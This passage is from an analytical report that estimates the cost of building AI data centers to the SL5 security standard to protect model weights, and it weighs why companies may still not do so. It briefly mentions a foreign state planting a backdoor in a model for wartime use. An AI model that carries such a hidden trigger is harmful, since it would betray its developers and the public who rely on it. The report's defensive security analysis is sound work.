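Power and cooling equipment can mostly stay outside the secure enclosure because it holds no model weights. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and substations usually stand outdoors, and Epoch AI looks for them in satellite images to find data centers. A company that also feared sabotage would have to guard this equipment, but could do so with fences and sensors.

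The secure area has to include every chip that trains the protected model, because those chips process the model's weights. It also has to include the network between the chips, the computers that control them, and the storage for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A thief who took a recent checkpoint would have most of the finished model's value. The Foundation for American Innovation also counts training data and proprietary algorithms among the assets at risk, so a company may want to enclose the systems that hold them too.

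New data from outside is an exception, because the SL5 draft requires a separate staging area where staff and software check it for attacks before it enters the secure network.

#### Offices and research secrets

Most of a company's employees could work outside the secure facility. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Sella Nevo, who was lead author of RAND's report on model weights, says that most work at AI companies doesn't require direct read access to a frontier model's full weights. Nevo rejects the idea that SL5 would put a whole organization in a SCIF.

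Enclosing employees' offices in secure space makes a big difference to them but only a small one to construction costs. Offices for 1,000 people at 150 square feet each would take up 150,000 square feet, compared with about 4 million for a gigawatt cluster's data center.

Some researchers would still need secure rooms away from the cluster. In *Security*, a talk on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, Thiergart (2025) says it would be extremely hard to persuade frontier engineers to move to remote data centers. The later SL5 draft allows remote offices, for example in San Francisco, but they must meet the same building rules and connect through encrypted links. A company would have to pay for those offices even if its cluster were small.

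Protecting research ideas could expand the secure area. Thiergart says these ideas are harder to secure than weights, because a valuable idea may fit in a few lines of code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes protections that extend to remote work, travel and communication, but leaves each company to decide which insights are worth the cost.

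#### Enclosing only some of the chips

If only 40 percent of a gigawatt cluster handled protected weights, the middle estimate would fall from $2.7 billion to about $1.1 billion. But both the chips that train a model and the chips that run it must hold its weights. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* says running models and continuing research appear to take a growing share of computing. Enclosing only the training chips would therefore leave unprotected a growing share of the machines that hold the weights.

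The SL5 draft allows some savings by letting AI models run research experiments outside the Weight Enclaves, on machines that don't need shielded racks. Those machines must still be in a Red Zone. Only fully separate systems, such as those serving older public models, can stay in an ordinary data center.

A company or government could also start with a small facility that only runs a finished model. MIRI notes that a modern server rack has enough memory for more than two copies of even the largest frontier models. A few racks could therefore do useful work, while training needs the whole cluster.

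RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities of this kind for inference, which means running a trained model. The design splits the system into strictly separated parts, connects them with data diodes that let data travel in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check the rules for exchanging data between them. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 as a whole, but it now concludes that organizations could build these narrower facilities with proven technology.

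The facilities are secure partly because they have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. These restrictions also limit what they can do, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not general use. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) found limited benefit in adding security controls to a general-purpose design. Its secure AI data center has similar limits: no networking, few people on site, and users who can tolerate delays and interruptions. These limits would also reduce the number of links, entrances and deliveries to protect, but a company that changes its training software every day would find them hard to accept.

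Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* recommends that the US government build small inference pilots before full-scale SL5 facilities. The pilots could test the technology, train staff, and provide emergency protection for models that turn out to need it after training. Nevo expects the full-scale facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars, but that figure covers the whole program, not just the added cost of security.

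A pilot would be cheap in total but expensive per megawatt. The NSA budgeted about $10 million for construction security at each of its three large buildings. If planning and guarding the construction of a pilot with eight Vera Rubin racks, which draw about 1.8 megawatts, cost the same, it would add $5.7 million per megawatt, compared with $10,000 per megawatt for a one-gigawatt cluster. A small site would probably need less guarding than the NSA's buildings, but even a tenth of that sum would be $570,000 per megawatt.

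## What share of a cluster's capital cost would the secure facility take?

Building to SCIF standard with RF shielding would take about 6 percent of the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI cluster, according to the middle item-by-item estimate. The low and high estimates are 2 and 11 percent, and the NSA's budgets for its Utah and Fort Meade data centers suggest about 3 percent. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of this share for a frontier cluster, so all of these figures are calculations, and many of their inputs come from office buildings.

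### The formula

A secure site has some costs that it pays once, whatever its size, and others that grow with the cluster. Dividing both by what the cluster would cost without secure construction gives the share. In words:

share = fixed cost / total capital cost + other security costs per megawatt / capital cost per megawatt

In symbols:

share = F/(kP) + (aα + m)/k

- F is the fixed cost, such as the construction security plan and the control room.
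- P is the cluster's power in megawatts.
- k is the ordinary capital cost per megawatt.
- α is the secure floor area per megawatt, in square feet.
- a is the security premium per square foot.
- m is any other premium per megawatt, such as power filters or shielded racks.

Only the F/(kP) term falls as the cluster grows. The rest of the share is the same at 100 megawatts as at five gigawatts, as long as the design doesn't change.

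Because k excludes secure construction, the formula gives the percentage by which security raises the capital cost. Adding the premium to the denominator converts that percentage, s, into a share of the total, s/(1 + s), so 6.1 percent becomes 5.7 percent. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs.

### What $100 per square foot does

This estimate sets k at $44 million, Epoch AI's figure for the typical cost per megawatt of server power, and α at 4,000 square feet per megawatt. It leaves out F and m for now. A premium of $100 per square foot then adds $400,000 per megawatt. For a gigawatt, that is $0.4 billion, or 0.9 percent of the $44 billion capital cost.

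The premium would have to reach $1,100 per square foot to make up 10 percent of the cluster's capital cost. That is about two and a half times the $442 per square foot estimated for an ordinary government office, including its floor, roof and lighting.

The break-even premium is 0.10 × k/α, so it depends heavily on how much floor area the company encloses. The table compares the 4,000 square feet assumed here with the computer halls alone and with a building as spacious as the NSA's Fort Meade computing center.

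| Secure floor per megawatt | Share added by each $100 per sq ft | Premium that takes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 sq ft (halls only) | 0.3% | $2,930 per sq ft |
| 4,000 sq ft | 0.9% | $1,100 per sq ft |
| 10,000 sq ft (Fort Meade) | 2.3% | $440 per sq ft |

### Small clusters pay more

If the fixed cost F is $200 million, it alone would be about 45 percent of the capital cost of a 10-megawatt cluster, 4.5 percent at 100 megawatts and 0.45 percent at 1,000 megawatts. The share would fall below 10 percent at about 45 megawatts.

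The $200 million figure is only an illustration, and is probably far too high. The NSA budgeted roughly $10 million for construction security at each of its large buildings. A fixed cost of that size would be 2.3 percent of the cost of a 10-megawatt cluster and a negligible share for a gigawatt cluster. It would still matter for a pilot with eight Vera Rubin racks, at 13 percent of the cluster's cost.

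### The low, middle and high estimates

The item-by-item estimate of the premium comes to $227, $669 or $1,230 per square foot. For a one-gigawatt cluster, that would be 2.1, 6.1 or 11.2 percent of the capital cost.

Those premiums spread the costs of guarding the builders and protecting the site over the floor area, although much of both is a one-time cost for each site. To compare clusters of different sizes, the next table moves these costs into F, using the $38 million that the NSA budgeted for its Fort Meade operations building. The high estimate has an F of only $28 million because it keeps guarded construction in the premium per square foot, as the USACE model does.

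| Estimate | a, per sq ft | F | 10 MW | 100 MW | 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: no shielding or sound control | $177 | $38 million | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Middle: shielded | $619 | $38 million | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| High: shielded, with the most guarding | $1,193 | $28 million | 17% | 11% | 11% |

Above 100 megawatts, the share hardly changes with cluster size. The estimates for 10 megawatts are probably too high, because the site-protection cost used for the 40,000-square-foot building comes from a building 19 times its size. Using the $2.2 million budgeted for site protection at the much smaller Guam command center instead would lower the middle estimate at 10 megawatts from 14 percent to about 8 percent.

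The high estimate is hard to believe at any size. It uses USACE's factor for the highest threat, which assumes a construction security team works at a "25% observation level", compared with 9 percent for a low or medium threat. The resulting guarding cost is far above the NSA's budgets. USACE describes its model as a tool for preparing budget requests that should be refined once the project has a construction security plan.

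### Checking the estimates against other prices

The $1.3 million to $1.4 million per megawatt implied by the NSA's budgets for Utah and Fort Meade is about 3 percent of k.

Commercial SCIF prices provide another check, though contractors quote the full price, not the premium over ordinary construction. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) gives around $500 per square foot for larger SCIFs and often over $1,000 for small or complex ones. Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* reports that construction frequently costs more than $500 per square foot.

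Those prices include what an ordinary office would cost anyway. According to MBA Newslink's *Geopolitical Headwinds, Labor Constraints Reshape Office Fit-Out Costs, JLL Reports*, the property firm JLL found that fitting out a medium-quality office now costs nearly $300 per square foot. Subtracting $300 leaves a premium of $200 per square foot for a large SCIF and $700 for a complex one, which would be 1.8 and 6.4 percent of a cluster's capital cost.

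Adamo Security typically sees costs of $600 to $750 per square foot when a contractor converts existing space. The same subtraction gives 2.7 to 4.1 percent. But the company says an 8,000-square-foot SCIF can cost less than $300 per square foot, which would leave no premium. Its prices depend on whether the builder can reuse existing power and cooling systems, and the cheapest projects presumably have no shielding.

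These checks mostly fall between the low and middle estimates, but they share a weakness, because an office needs far less power filtering and far fewer coolant openings than a data center.

#### The nearest published figures

MIRI comes closest to publishing this share. It estimates that the parts for its side-channel defenses would cost less than 1 percent of the price of the cluster they protect. For a pod of Blackwell racks, its estimate is 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' price, which comes to 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the cost of a whole cluster at $44 million per megawatt.

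This price covers much less than a SCIF would include, and it is uncertain. Manufacturers currently make most of the necessary power filters by hand and to order. MIRI gives a wide range because it had trouble estimating what those filters would cost in volume.

Securing a cluster used for training could cost more than the headline figure suggests. Inspectors could stop hidden signals in the optical fibers by converting all the light leaving a pod into electrical signals and back. A training pod would need hundreds of high-performance transceivers for this, which MIRI estimates would cost a single-digit percentage of the cost of the servers. If that were 5 percent, and the servers made up all of Epoch's $30 million of IT hardware per megawatt, the transceivers alone would account for 3.4 percent of the capital cost. MIRI suggests optical taps as a cheaper alternative.

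Inspections are less of a problem for a gigawatt cluster. Destroying ten racks to look for hidden devices would cost about $40 million each time, or 0.1 percent of the cluster's capital cost.

Security Industry Association (2025) gives an older rule of thumb that physical security takes 1 to 1.5 percent of the build cost of an ordinary data center. If the build cost is taken to be Epoch's $14 million facility cost, that is $35 to $53 per square foot. The middle estimate includes $37 per square foot for alarms, access control and site protection, so an ordinary operator may already be paying for most of that item. Removing it from the estimate would lower the secure facility's share of capital cost by only 0.3 percentage points.

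### The same premium with different denominators

A premium of $500 per square foot adds $2.0 million per megawatt, which can look trivial or alarming depending on the total it is compared with.

| Denominator | Ordinary cost per megawatt | Share taken by a $500 premium |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster | $44 million | 4.5% |
| Facility cost | $14 million | 14% |
| Land and buildings | $5.2 million | 39% |
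| Yearly cost of the whole cluster | $9.0 million a year | 2.9% |

The cost of land and buildings is Bernstein's October figure, converted to IT power. The yearly share uses Epoch AI's capital recovery factor of 0.13 for facilities.

The right denominator depends on who pays. A company that buys both the building and the chips would pay 4.5 percent more. A developer that builds the data center and leases it to an AI company doesn't buy the chips, so it would have to raise 14 percent more money and recover the extra through the rent.

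Security's share of construction costs is easily confused with its share of the whole cluster's cost. In the NSA's budgets, possible security items made up 14 to 16 percent of construction costs, which exclude the computers. The same percentages of Epoch's figure for facility cost would be $2.0 million to $2.2 million per megawatt, or about 5 percent of the cost of the whole cluster.

### How the share changes with the inputs

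The table starts from the middle estimate for a gigawatt cluster and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Premium per megawatt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.7 million | 6.1% |
| IT hardware costs twice as much | $2.7 million | 3.6% |
| IT hardware costs half as much | $2.7 million | 9.2% |
| Company encloses only the halls, 1,500 sq ft per megawatt | $1.0 million | 2.3% |
| Building is as spacious as Fort Meade, 10,000 sq ft per megawatt | $6.7 million | 15% |
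| Each rack needs a $100,000 enclosure | $3.4 million | 7.8% |
| Power filters cost $1.5 million per megawatt | $4.2 million | 9.5% |
| Contingency and supervision add 12% | $3.0 million | 6.8% |
| Builder has to do all the secure construction twice | $5.2 million | 12% |
| Company has to replace a finished ordinary data center | $16.7 million | 38% |

#### Chip prices

The more a cluster's chips cost, the smaller the share of capital cost that security takes. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives $35 billion to $60 billion for a gigawatt data center on the ground. The middle premium would take 7.6 percent of the capital cost at the low end of that range and 4.5 percent at the high end.

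The share can therefore change with the estimated cost of the cluster, even if the facility's cost stays the same. In October, Bernstein cut its estimate from about $54 billion to $45 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which would raise the share from 4.9 to 5.9 percent. Epoch's newer figure, $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, would raise it to 7 percent.

#### Floor area

The secure floor area affects the share most. Doubling it has the same effect as doubling the premium per square foot, but its plausible range is much wider, from 230 square feet per megawatt for just the Vera Rubin racks and their aisles to 10,000 for a building like Fort Meade.

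The range narrows to 5 to 7 percent of the cluster's capital cost for a building designed for modern computers, assuming the 3,300 to 4,700 square feet per megawatt that Oak Ridge National Laboratory plans.

Shrinking the secure area saves less than the table implies, because power and coolant still have to cross the boundary. If filters cost $1.5 million per megawatt, enclosing only the halls would cut the share from 9.5 to 5.7 percent, and the filters would then cost more than all the other security work.

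Smaller design choices, such as soundproofing, also affect the cost. Adamo Security says that specifying interior walls and doors rated STC 50 when STC 45 would be enough can add more than 15 percent to the cost of a project. For a SCIF costing $500 per square foot, 15 percent is $75 per square foot, or 0.7 percent of a cluster's capital cost.

#### Racks and filters

A Blackwell cluster has about 7.6 racks per megawatt, so every $100,000 spent securing each rack adds 1.7 percentage points to the facility's share of capital cost. Vera Rubin racks draw more power, so there are fewer per megawatt and the same spending per rack adds 1.0 point. For the most sensitive systems, Thiergart and colleagues call for shielded racks that meet the NSA 94-106 specification. With room for an AI rack's cooling and cables, these could cost far more than MIRI's simple sheet metal.

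If power filters made up 2 percent of the cost of shielding an office rather than the assumed 5 percent, they would add about 1.4 percentage points instead of 3.4.

#### Failed tests and rebuilding

DAVIS Construction advises builders to leave time in the schedule for repairs in case the shielding fails its tests. Many failures should be local, such as a leaking door seal or a badly bonded seam. Redoing a tenth of the secure construction would add about 0.6 percentage points to the facility's share of capital cost. Redoing all of it would add 5.6 points, so even a one-in-five chance of a full redo would raise the expected share by only 1.1 points.

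Converting a finished data center could cost much more. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with AI researchers and national security officials, argues that companies can't retrofit existing sites to adequate TEMPEST standards. One AI security expert it interviewed thought SL5 would almost certainly require completely new facilities. A company that had to rebuild would spend $14 million per megawatt on another data center plus the $2.7 million premium, a total of 38 percent of the original cluster's cost. This assumes that it can move the chips and has no other use for the old building. If it could use the old building for less sensitive work, most of the $14 million would not be a security cost.

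Delay can cost more than repairs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its total value. That is more than $5 million per megawatt, nearly twice the middle security premium. Area Development warns that accreditation times could double to between 24 and 36 months. Even if a company certified itself, its chips would sit idle while it repaired a failed shield. The formula leaves out this loss because it isn't a capital cost.

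### What would push the share above 10 percent

Starting from the middle estimate, any one of these changes would be enough for a gigawatt cluster:

- The total premium rises from $669 to more than $1,100 per square foot.
- The secure area grows from 4,000 to more than 6,600 square feet per megawatt.
- Securing each Blackwell rack costs more than about $227,000.
- The cluster's ordinary cost falls below $27 million per megawatt. If the facility still cost $14 million, the price of IT hardware would have to fall by more than half.

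None of these looks likely for a new, compact building, but smaller changes can add up. With filters at $1.5 million per megawatt and Epoch's newer capital cost of $38 million, the share is already 11 percent.

Security requirements for the hardware could also add more to the cost than secure construction does. *America's Superintelligence Project* argues that SL5 would in practice require components that are made in the US or highly trusted, while many parts of current clusters come from China. The share calculated here excludes these parts because they aren't facility costs. But with IT hardware at $30 million per megawatt, a 9 percent increase in its price would cost as much as the middle estimate of the premium for secure construction.

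## Does a small share show that money is not the constraint?

A small share shows only in a limited sense that money is not the constraint. It suggests that the largest AI companies could afford secure buildings, but not that the buildings would be worth the money to them. Building securely may also take more time and leave less computing available, and either loss could be worth as much as the construction premium. Much of the benefit would go to people outside the company. For new clusters, weak commercial incentives and the value of time look like bigger obstacles than the purchase price.

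### The argument, step by step

The argument runs as follows:

1. Building a one-gigawatt cluster to SCIF standard would add about 6 percent to its capital cost.
2. Companies already pay the other $44 billion.
3. A company that can raise $44 billion can probably raise $46.7 billion.
4. Therefore something other than money stops companies from building this way.

Nobody appears to have published the argument in exactly this form, so these steps are a reconstruction. The closest statement is in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report by Gladstone AI. A cyber operative interviewed for it said that AI companies "have funds, but not for this", and that their smart people lack the relevant skills. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage makes a similar point about AI security in general, arguing that companies have to hire people and buy equipment, but that the main burden is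 slower work.

Gladstone AI also describes a case that fits the argument well. In November 2024 it visited an AI data center with former special forces operators, who saw a way to put the $2 billion facility out of action for six months or more with an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000. Preventing it would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. At $300,000, the fix would be 0.015 percent of the facility's value, so its price can hardly explain why the vulnerability was still there. More likely, nobody had thought of it, since Gladstone AI says every widely cited assessment it knew of had overlooked the threat. The published account is heavily redacted and so hard to check, and the case involves a cheap add-on, which is very different from a shielded building.

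### Affordable but not worthwhile

The conclusion can be false even if the first three steps are true, because money can be a constraint in two ways. A company may be unable to fund the premium, or it may be able to fund it but expect a poor return. The facility-security share is evidence only about whether the company can fund the premium.

A company given $2.7 billion for each gigawatt it builds might well build a secure cluster if it had to spend the money on secure construction, but it might buy more chips if it could spend the money on anything. At Bernstein's June price of $9.1 million per rack, $1 billion buys about 110 Vera Rubin racks. A rival that skipped secure construction could spend the whole $2.7 billion on about 60 megawatts of extra ordinary cluster capacity, including the buildings.

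This comparison assumes that the company can find power for the extra racks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, considers new power generation the greatest bottleneck to building multi-gigawatt clusters. A company that has spare cash but lacks power for more racks gives up less computing when it pays for shielding, which supports the original argument.

The company that pays for the building may also have little reason to protect the weights. According to Gladstone AI, data center builders and operators usually take their security requirements from customer contracts. A developer that leases out the building would pay an extra 19 percent of the facility cost to protect a tenant's property, so the tenant would probably have to ask for the added security.

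Amazon's data centers for Top Secret government work show that a commercial company will build classified computing facilities when its customer requires them. This suggests that demand matters a great deal, though it doesn't establish whether Amazon could do the same at gigawatt scale.

A company might also decline to spend the 6 percent because a secure building blocks only some of the routes to a model's weights. If the company doesn't also vet its staff and inspect its hardware, an attacker can use another route. The company therefore has to compare the benefit with the cost of the whole security program, which is much larger than the construction premium.

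### The cost of a delay

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, modeled how much value the owner of a 100-megawatt US data center would lose by opening late. They counted the center's value over a 12-year life plus its remaining value at the end. The table's figures are their results multiplied by ten, to scale them to a gigawatt, and divided by the 4 million square feet assumed for a gigawatt cluster.

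| Delay | Loss at 100 MW | Loss at 1 GW, scaled | Construction premium of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million | $1.8 billion | $445 per sq ft |
| 6 months | $353 million | $3.5 billion | $880 per sq ft |
| 12 months | $543 million | $5.4 billion | $1,360 per sq ft |
| 18 months | $877 million | $8.8 billion | $2,190 per sq ft |

The middle premium of $2.7 billion is equivalent to a delay of about four and a half months. The $1.4 billion premium implied by the NSA's budgets is equivalent to a delay of less than two and a half months.

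These losses reduce life-cycle value and aren't capital costs, so they don't belong in the facility-security share. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt facility earns nearly $200 million a month once it reaches full capacity. A three-month delay would postpone almost $600 million of revenue, but the loss is only $178 million, presumably because the owner collects most of the revenue later and also postpones some spending.

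Chips usually arrive near the end of construction, which limits how much money sits idle during a delay. If a shield failed its test after the chips arrived, the delay would be more expensive. By Epoch AI's figures, IT hardware for a gigawatt costs about $7.2 billion a year, so leaving it idle for three months would waste about $1.8 billion. Adding this to the Carnegie figure would count part of the loss twice.

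An AI developer could lose more from a delay than Carnegie's model estimates. The model assumes that the owner pays from its own cash flow, but a company that borrows also owes interest during the delay, and its lenders may renegotiate or withdraw. A company that trains models also loses research time, and with it some of the improvements that would have helped it build the next model.

The estimates are also less precise than they look. In the model, the first six months of delay cost $353 million, the next six cost $190 million, and the six after that cost $334 million. Nothing about secure construction explains why the cost would fall and then rise again. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put more trust in the model's trends than in its specific figures, and scaling up to a gigawatt adds another assumption.

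#### Whether secure construction would cause a delay

There is no good public estimate of how much later a secure cluster would open. Stolley and colleagues estimate that accreditation takes 12 to 18 months for leased offices. If a gigawatt cluster had to wait that long after construction, the lost value would be $5.4 billion to $8.8 billion, or two to three times the middle premium.

A company can do much of the approval work before and during construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that US data centers take about 24 months from project approval until the chips are running, and much of that time may go to waiting for power. Shielding finished during that wait would not delay the project. The delay caused by security could therefore cost anywhere from nothing to more than the building work.

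Delay complicates the argument because it makes secure construction more expensive than the capital share suggests, and may also be a constraint that money can't always remove. A company can hire extra crews to install shielding faster, but an official may take just as long to review the plans however much the company offers to spend.

Companies pay for speed when they can. Energy Central reported in June 2026 that the developer QTS was paying $55 million to get a power line for its one-gigawatt Iowa campus four months early. Scaled up, the Carnegie model gives a value of about $2.4 billion for those four months, more than 40 times what QTS paid. The gap doesn't mean the model is wrong by a factor of 40, because the price of the faster line could be far below its value to QTS, and the whole campus may not have depended on it. Still, the $55 million comes from a real transaction, while the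 $2.4 billion is a model's estimate.

### The cost of lost computing

If security measures reduced a cluster's throughput by 5 percent, they would waste about $1.5 billion of its $30 billion in IT hardware. The 5 percent is an assumption. Walls and RF shielding shouldn't slow the chips, but other parts of SL5 probably would.

The best measurements are for confidential computing, which uses hardware features to keep data and model weights encrypted except inside a protected environment. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) compared runs on the same machine with the protection on and off. With it on, throughput fell by 10 to 13 percent for training on eight chips, about 3.6 percent for a large model answering requests at realistic answer lengths, and less than 1 percent for a well-configured workload on a single chip.

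Most of the performance loss in training came from encrypting traffic between chips. Splitting a model over four chips instead of eight cut the loss in inference from around 3 percent to 1.5 percent. Training exchanges much more data between chips, so its performance loss is larger.

NVIDIA also published its own inference tests in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. The article advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance. Its results show throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on prompt length and the number of requests handled at once.

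Applied to $30 billion of hardware, these measurements give the following losses:

| Workload | Throughput lost | Hardware value lost per GW |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative assumption | 5% | $1.5 billion |
| Inference, NVIDIA's tests | 1.0–7.5% | $0.3–2.3 billion |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% | $3.0–3.9 billion |

For training, the loss would exceed the middle construction premium, and it would recur with each generation of chips unless the technology improved. But the training test covered only eight chips on one machine. A gigawatt cluster also sends data between machines, so the same percentage may not apply there.

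These tests may also understate the loss at SL5, because the protection they measured isn't sufficient for that level. Thiergart and colleagues say that Blackwell relies on the server's main processor for some protections that the AI chip should provide itself. NVIDIA's normal threat model also excludes physical attacks on the chip. More secure hardware might be slower, although a design made for this purpose might be faster.

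Security incidents can waste computing time too. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that lost compute time complicates decisions about containing a breach and recovering from it. The hardware and facility for a one-gigawatt cluster cost about $9 billion a year, so shutting it down for one day would waste about $25 million. A nervous operator could easily lose a lot of money investigating false alarms.

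### Who benefits from preventing a theft

A company has a good financial reason to build securely if its expected savings exceed its costs:

r × L > C + D + T

Over the life of the cluster, r is the reduction in the chance of theft, L is the company's own loss if a theft happens, C is the construction premium, D is the cost of delay and T is the cost of lost throughput.

Suppose a secure building reduced the chance of theft by 10 percentage points and caused no delay or slowdown. A premium of $2.7 billion would then be worth paying only if the company expected a theft to cost it more than $27 billion. Adding a three-month delay and a 5 percent loss of throughput raises the total cost to about $6 billion and the required loss to about $60 billion. The 10-point reduction is only an illustration, and a building that left most other routes to theft open might reduce the risk much less.

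A company might not lose that much from a theft. If a thief copies the weights, the company still has them and can keep selling access to the model. Its largest loss would probably be its lead over rivals. Brundage adds that the public may never learn of the theft, in which case it wouldn't hurt the company's reputation either.

A breach could harm others far more than it harms the developer. In their IAPS report on data center security, Grunewald and Brass Gershovich argue that companies are likely to underinvest because some of the harm from a breach falls on others, including competitors and national security. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in a model so it can use it in wartime. The backdoor might not affect the developer's profits at all in peacetime.

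If others stood to lose $100 billion, the same 10-point reduction would be worth $10 billion to them. Secure construction would then be a good investment for society even if it were a poor one for the company. This explanation is consistent with a low share, but it also means that money could change the outcome if a government or customer paid for the benefit the company doesn't receive.

#### Competition between companies

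Competition makes the company's decision harder. Nevo calls the result a race to the bottom, in which a company that invests heavily in security falls behind if other leading companies don't. Brundage judged that no leading developer was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. If that is right, even a three-month delay could use up most of a company's lead.

A company might accept the cost if it knew its rivals were doing the same. But AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, points out that outsiders can't easily tell how secure a company is. Each company can therefore reasonably suspect the others of cutting corners on security. The safety policies the blog reviewed also let companies weaken some safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without them.

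A recognized standard could help with this by letting companies show customers, insurers and investors what they have built. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich recommend one partly for that reason.

Proposals to improve security differ in what they offer companies. Gladstone AI wants the government to pay directly for the security of a national AI project. IFP would give companies faster permits and help with power in return for security commitments. Thiergart similarly suggests tying cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to meeting a security level.

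The government could offer to speed up a project instead of giving the company cash. By the Carnegie estimates, bringing a gigawatt cluster online five months early would more than cover the middle construction premium. This would work only if the government were able to speed up the project.

IFP is also the clearest source against the argument that money is not the constraint, because it names cost and expertise as the key problems. It is concerned that a company that spends enough to stop state hackers may fall behind its rivals, but it doesn't claim that companies lack the cash.

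Nevo proposes that the government own SL5 facilities and run them with private partners. The facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, but an ordinary gigawatt cluster already costs that much, so the price isn't evidence of an enormous security premium.

### Obstacles that money can't quickly remove

Several factors other than money could hold back secure construction. They don't all affect the same projects, and more money would resolve some of them, given enough time.

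#### Time and existing buildings

An AI security expert told Gladstone AI that even SL4 would take 1.5 to 2 years and a massive investment. Gladstone AI doubts that existing sites can be converted, partly because several research teams preliminarily concluded that they can't. One difficulty is that servers may need to be placed far from the inner and outer walls, which would change the layout of the whole campus.

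This is a serious obstacle for a finished data center. It doesn't explain why a company would leave the shielding out of a building it hasn't designed yet, but each new ordinary building adds to the number that would be hard to convert later.

It is also hard to learn much from the lack of secure clusters today, because detailed security requirements are so new. The first draft of the SL5 Standard dates from March 2026. Clusters take about two years to go from approval to operation, so companies designed many of those now opening before anyone had written such requirements.

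#### People

Security vetting could limit a company more than the supply of concrete or steel does. Thiergart says US clearance procedures are too slow for the AI industry and that companies depend on many technical employees who aren't US citizens. The SL5 draft replaces government clearances with a private system of five levels. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether this system would be enough, and they say companies may also need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal authority. A company can't get these just by raising wages.

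This constraint probably matters more for running the cluster than for constructing it. The company would need enough vetted technicians to repair the machines and escort visitors, and it would have to start vetting them before the building opened.

A shortage of government accreditors is a weaker explanation, because a company that only wants to protect its own weights can certify itself under the SL5 draft.

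#### Suppliers and secret knowledge

Shielding suppliers might not be able to serve several gigawatt projects at once. Manufacturers still make most suitable power filters by hand, which suggests long waits at first. But a large, reliable order would give them a reason to expand, so money should help within a few years. There is very little public evidence on their capacity.

Other equipment may be harder to replace. Gladstone AI heard from data center operators that some components have no suppliers outside China. It also reports that one Taiwanese company makes 70 percent of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server even when it is off. Moving these supply chains would take years, so a company could finish a shielded building long before it had trusted equipment to put inside.

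Some of the necessary knowledge is secret. Gladstone AI says the actual standards for emanation protection are classified and that AI companies don't get regular briefings on the threats they face. Private engineers can use public specifications, but they may not know which extra protections matter. Government help could ease this constraint even without a subsidy.

Gladstone AI's evidence deserves some caution. Gladstone interviewed more than 100 specialists, but many are anonymous, and parts of its report are blacked out. It also argues for close government involvement in AI, which may have influenced its finding that only the government could solve several of the problems.

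#### Missing technology

Thiergart and colleagues say that chip security features take years to develop and that companies must approach chipmakers early in the design process. They also want companies to screen incoming training data for hidden attacks, although no method can yet do this reliably against skilled attackers. More research funding might help with both problems, but spending more on the facility would not.

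RAND now considers smaller secure inference facilities buildable, so if companies still don't build them over the next few years, missing technology will be a less likely explanation. For a full training cluster, the technical obstacles remain a plausible reason to wait.

### Is strong security too costly to operate?

Many people who accept that the building is affordable still think SL5 would be too burdensome to work under. AI Lab Watch expects the burden to be heavy, especially because SL5 would slow development, but this view is based on impressions from conversations with security people, not on measurements. Thiergart, who leads work on making SL5 possible, says that the strict separation of information usual in secret government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much to be workable.

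Under the draft standard, programmers have to test every program and get it cryptographically signed before it enters a Weight Enclave, and they can't write and run code interactively inside. A researcher used to changing a training run in minutes might have to wait hours or days, depending on how well the company has automated the process.

Brundage considers a 50 percent slowdown commercially untenable, though he says most individual measures have a much smaller effect. The danger comes from imposing all of them at once. He also worries that researchers might leave for a less restrictive competitor.

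If this view is right, the 6 percent share is nearly irrelevant to the decision. A company that spends $9 billion a year on a cluster would lose $900 million in value a year if restrictions made the cluster 10 percent less useful. The middle estimate of the construction premium is about $350 million a year on the same basis.

There are reasons to expect a smaller slowdown. Most work doesn't require direct access to the weights, so Brundage favors concentrating protection on them and giving employees controlled ways to use the model. He also expects the cost to fall as companies share tools and learn from pilot projects.

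#### Building now and deciding later

A company can also build a secure facility without following every SL5 rule inside it right away. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch on the full protections within six months of deciding they need them. Nevo argues that developing the necessary tools doesn't by itself slow AI progress.

The decision then depends on whether the company is likely to need SL5 during the building's life, rather than on whether SL5 is tolerable today. Secure construction adds $2.7 billion per gigawatt now, while replacing an ordinary building with a secure one later would cost $16.7 billion. Ignoring interest, paying the premium now would be cheaper if the chance of needing SL5 were above 16 percent.

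That threshold assumes the old building becomes worthless. If the company could reuse it at full value, waiting would cost only the premium plus the cost of any delay. With a one-year delay, that would total $8.1 billion, and the threshold would rise to about 33 percent. A company that expects AI models to become major targets for foreign states should find either threshold quite low. One that expects the government to build its own facilities might still prefer to wait.

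### Does tighter financing change the answer?

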